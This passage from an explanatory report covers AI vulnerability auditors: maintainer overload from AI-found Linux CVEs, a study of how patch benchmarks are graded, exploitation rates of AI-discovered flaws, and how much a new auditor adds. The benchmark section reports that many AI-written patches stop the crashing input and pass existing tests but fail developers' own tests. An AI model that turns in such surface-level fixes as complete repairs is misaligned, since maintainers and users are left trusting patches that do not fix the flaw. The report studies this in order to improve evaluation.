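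Even correct reports can arrive faster than maintainers can handle them. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of CVEs fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000. In September, kernel maintainers said they were "completely overwhelmed", according to *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* in Tom's Hardware.

Some finders hold reports back for this reason. In *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic says he had several hundred possible kernel bugs that he had not reported because he had not yet validated them and did not want to send maintainers "potential slop". A faster auditor would have added to his backlog without getting any bugs fixed sooner.

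By November there were signs that the pressure on maintainers was easing. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) relays a report that Torvalds, the creator of Linux, thinks the worst may be over. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that AI-written fixes outnumbered bug reports in one part of the kernel. An auditor that supplies a good fix saves maintainers much of the work, but a bad fix gives them something else to check.

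### When a patch is a fix

The usual way to grade a patch is to rebuild the program, run the triggering input again and check that the program no longer crashes. Suppose a 200-byte message crashes the message program from the start of this report. A patch that rejects only 200-byte messages would pass this check, although a 201-byte message would still overwrite memory. A patch that rejects every message would also pass. Running the program's existing tests should catch the patch that rejects every message, but probably not the one that rejects only 200-byte messages.

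Le, Shi and Xing (2026) add another check in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. When programmers repair a flaw, they often write new tests for the behaviour they want. The researchers took these tests from the original fixes of 112 old bugs in 84 projects and ran them on patches written by AI agents.

One of the bugs was in a PHP function that produces a range of numbers. The function crashed when it received a number and a list. An obvious patch rejects any pair in which one value is not text. This stops the crash and passes PHP's old tests, but it also stops people from combining a number with a number written as text, which PHP deliberately allows. The developers' fix kept that feature, and their new test checks for it.

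The table shows how three models did on all 112 bugs.

| Model | Stopped the triggering input | Passed existing tests | Passed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 had a near-perfect score on the benchmark by the usual measure, but about a third of its patches that stopped the triggering input failed the developer's test. The models scored almost the same on the existing tests.

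Failing a developer's test does not prove that a patch is bad, because the test may require one particular design when another would be equally safe. Le and colleagues therefore treat the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. The size of the gap is still plausible, since experts in the AI Cyber Challenge study rejected a similar share of the patches that had passed every automatic check. The 90% patch scores on *BountyBench* may be too high for the same reason.

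#### How the set-up changes the score

Le and colleagues also varied the information they gave Claude Sonnet 4.0. When they told it how to build and test each project, the share of C and C++ patches that stopped the triggering input rose from 72% to 92%, while the share that passed the developer's test rose from 28% to 36%. The C and C++ set had only 25 bugs, so the 20-point rise comes from five patches, and the researchers ran each condition once. The instructions made little difference for Go and Rust, whose projects nearly all use the same standard commands.

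Giving the model the proof of concept, the input that triggers the vulnerability, helped only if the model could read it. For Go, where the input was a short program, success in stopping it from triggering the vulnerability rose from 69.4% to 95.2%. For C and C++, where the input was usually a file of raw data, success stayed at 92%. Benchmarks that supply a proof of concept can therefore differ greatly in how much they help the model.

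Other problems came from the testing setup. Claude Code sent every command to a second model for a safety check, but the researchers' system had no connection to that model, so each command was delayed by about two minutes. Large projects were affected most because they need many commands. In another case, an agent repaired a flaw correctly and added its own test. The grader then failed to insert the developer's test into the same file and marked the patch as a failure. Such collisions could affect up to about 32% of the bugs in one run.

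Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found at least one of these problems in most of them. Of the five that people use with AI agents, none dealt with all nine of the factors they examined. They ask anyone who reports a patching score to publish:

- the exact prompt, including any instructions for individual bugs
- the tools the agent could use and how much of the network it could reach
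- where the source code came from and what the testers removed from it
- which checks a patch had to pass
- an analysis of the failures that separates bad patches from timeouts and faults in the test

The checklist does not include human review of the patches, which would be worthwhile for at least a sample because a developer's test covers only the behaviour the developer thought of. The checklist also omits the time needed for review, which a maintainer would want to know before accepting hundreds of generated patches.

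### Whether more findings mean more safety

Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 high- and critical-severity CVEs from notable organisations in July 2026, around five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Most of these flaws probably existed before the count rose, and finding them makes people safer only if repairs reach users before attackers learn of the flaws.

Many CVEs also matter little in practice. *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01* (Sultan, 2026) assessed all 481 kernel CVEs published in the first weeks of July. None appeared to need an industry-wide emergency patch, although a few were urgent for particular kinds of system. A CVE count weights them all equally, even though one of those few could matter more than hundreds of the others.

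Another possible measure is the share of flaws that attackers exploit. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) found evidence of real attacks on 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%. Among all vulnerabilities, the number newly exploited in the first half of 2026 equaled 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. Garrity concludes that AI-discovered vulnerabilities are no more likely to be exploited than others and that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm about them.

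These two percentages are not quite comparable. The 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, and about 30% of the newly exploited vulnerabilities had been public for more than a year. The 1,061 vulnerabilities behind the 1.3% came from a Berkeley list and Garrity's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). They are probably newer on average, so attackers have had less time to use them and the 1.3% is likely to rise. That figure is also imprecise because it rests on only 14 cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

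The exploitation rate may also be low because maintainers fixed flaws before attackers found them, and users then installed the updates. In that case, the AI-discovered flaws could be more dangerous than average and still have an average exploitation rate. Garrity accepts part of this argument, writing that AI gives defenders a chance to find and repair flaws first.

The overall trend fits both explanations. CVE publications rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while newly exploited vulnerabilities rose by only 10%. Attackers were attacking about 200 CVEs within a month of publication, about as many as in 2024 and 2025. This could mean that the extra CVEs were mostly unimportant, that fixes came in time, or that attackers can handle only so many flaws at once.

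To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need data that a count of CVEs doesn't include. They would have to compare AI-discovered flaws with others of the same age and severity in similar software, and record how quickly users installed the fixes. It would also help to know how often attackers were already using a flaw when an AI auditor found it.

### What a new auditor adds

A defender who already uses a fuzzer and a static analysis tool benefits from an AI auditor only if it finds flaws that both of them miss. Suppose the existing tools find 60 of the 100 flaws in a program. Auditor A finds 70, but the existing tools already find 55 of those, so it adds 15. Auditor B finds only 40, but 30 are new. Auditor B is the better purchase, though it would rank below Auditor A on any test that scores each system separately.

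In the AI Cyber Challenge, the teams' systems found 22 flaws that an ordinary fuzzer did not. Results on old software are less precise but also encouraging. Anthropic reports that many of the bugs Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, so years of human review and automated testing had not led to fixes.

AI auditors finding the same flaws is increasingly a problem. The security company Wiz independently discovered the PHP vulnerabilities that OpenAI's project was working on, and a third of the kernel flaws OpenAI found were already under discussion. For a maintainer, a second report of the same flaw is mostly extra work. But it also strengthens the case for fixing the flaw quickly, because if two teams of defenders can find it separately, an attacker probably can too.

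Tools can share false alarms as well. In the study by Xiong and Zhang, CodeQL, Semgrep and SonarQube all flagged the same 710 safe programs, more than half of the safe programs that any tool flagged. Only 14 false alarms were unique to CodeQL and 11 to Semgrep. A team that treated agreement among the three tools as confirmation would have accepted hundreds of false alarms. Tools that trace data through a program in similar ways tend to make the same mistakes, and two AI auditors built on the same model may do so too.

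A buyer can measure what an auditor adds by running it on code the existing tools have already checked. The useful results are the number of new flaws the maintainers confirm and the hours they spend on all the reports, including wrong ones and duplicates.
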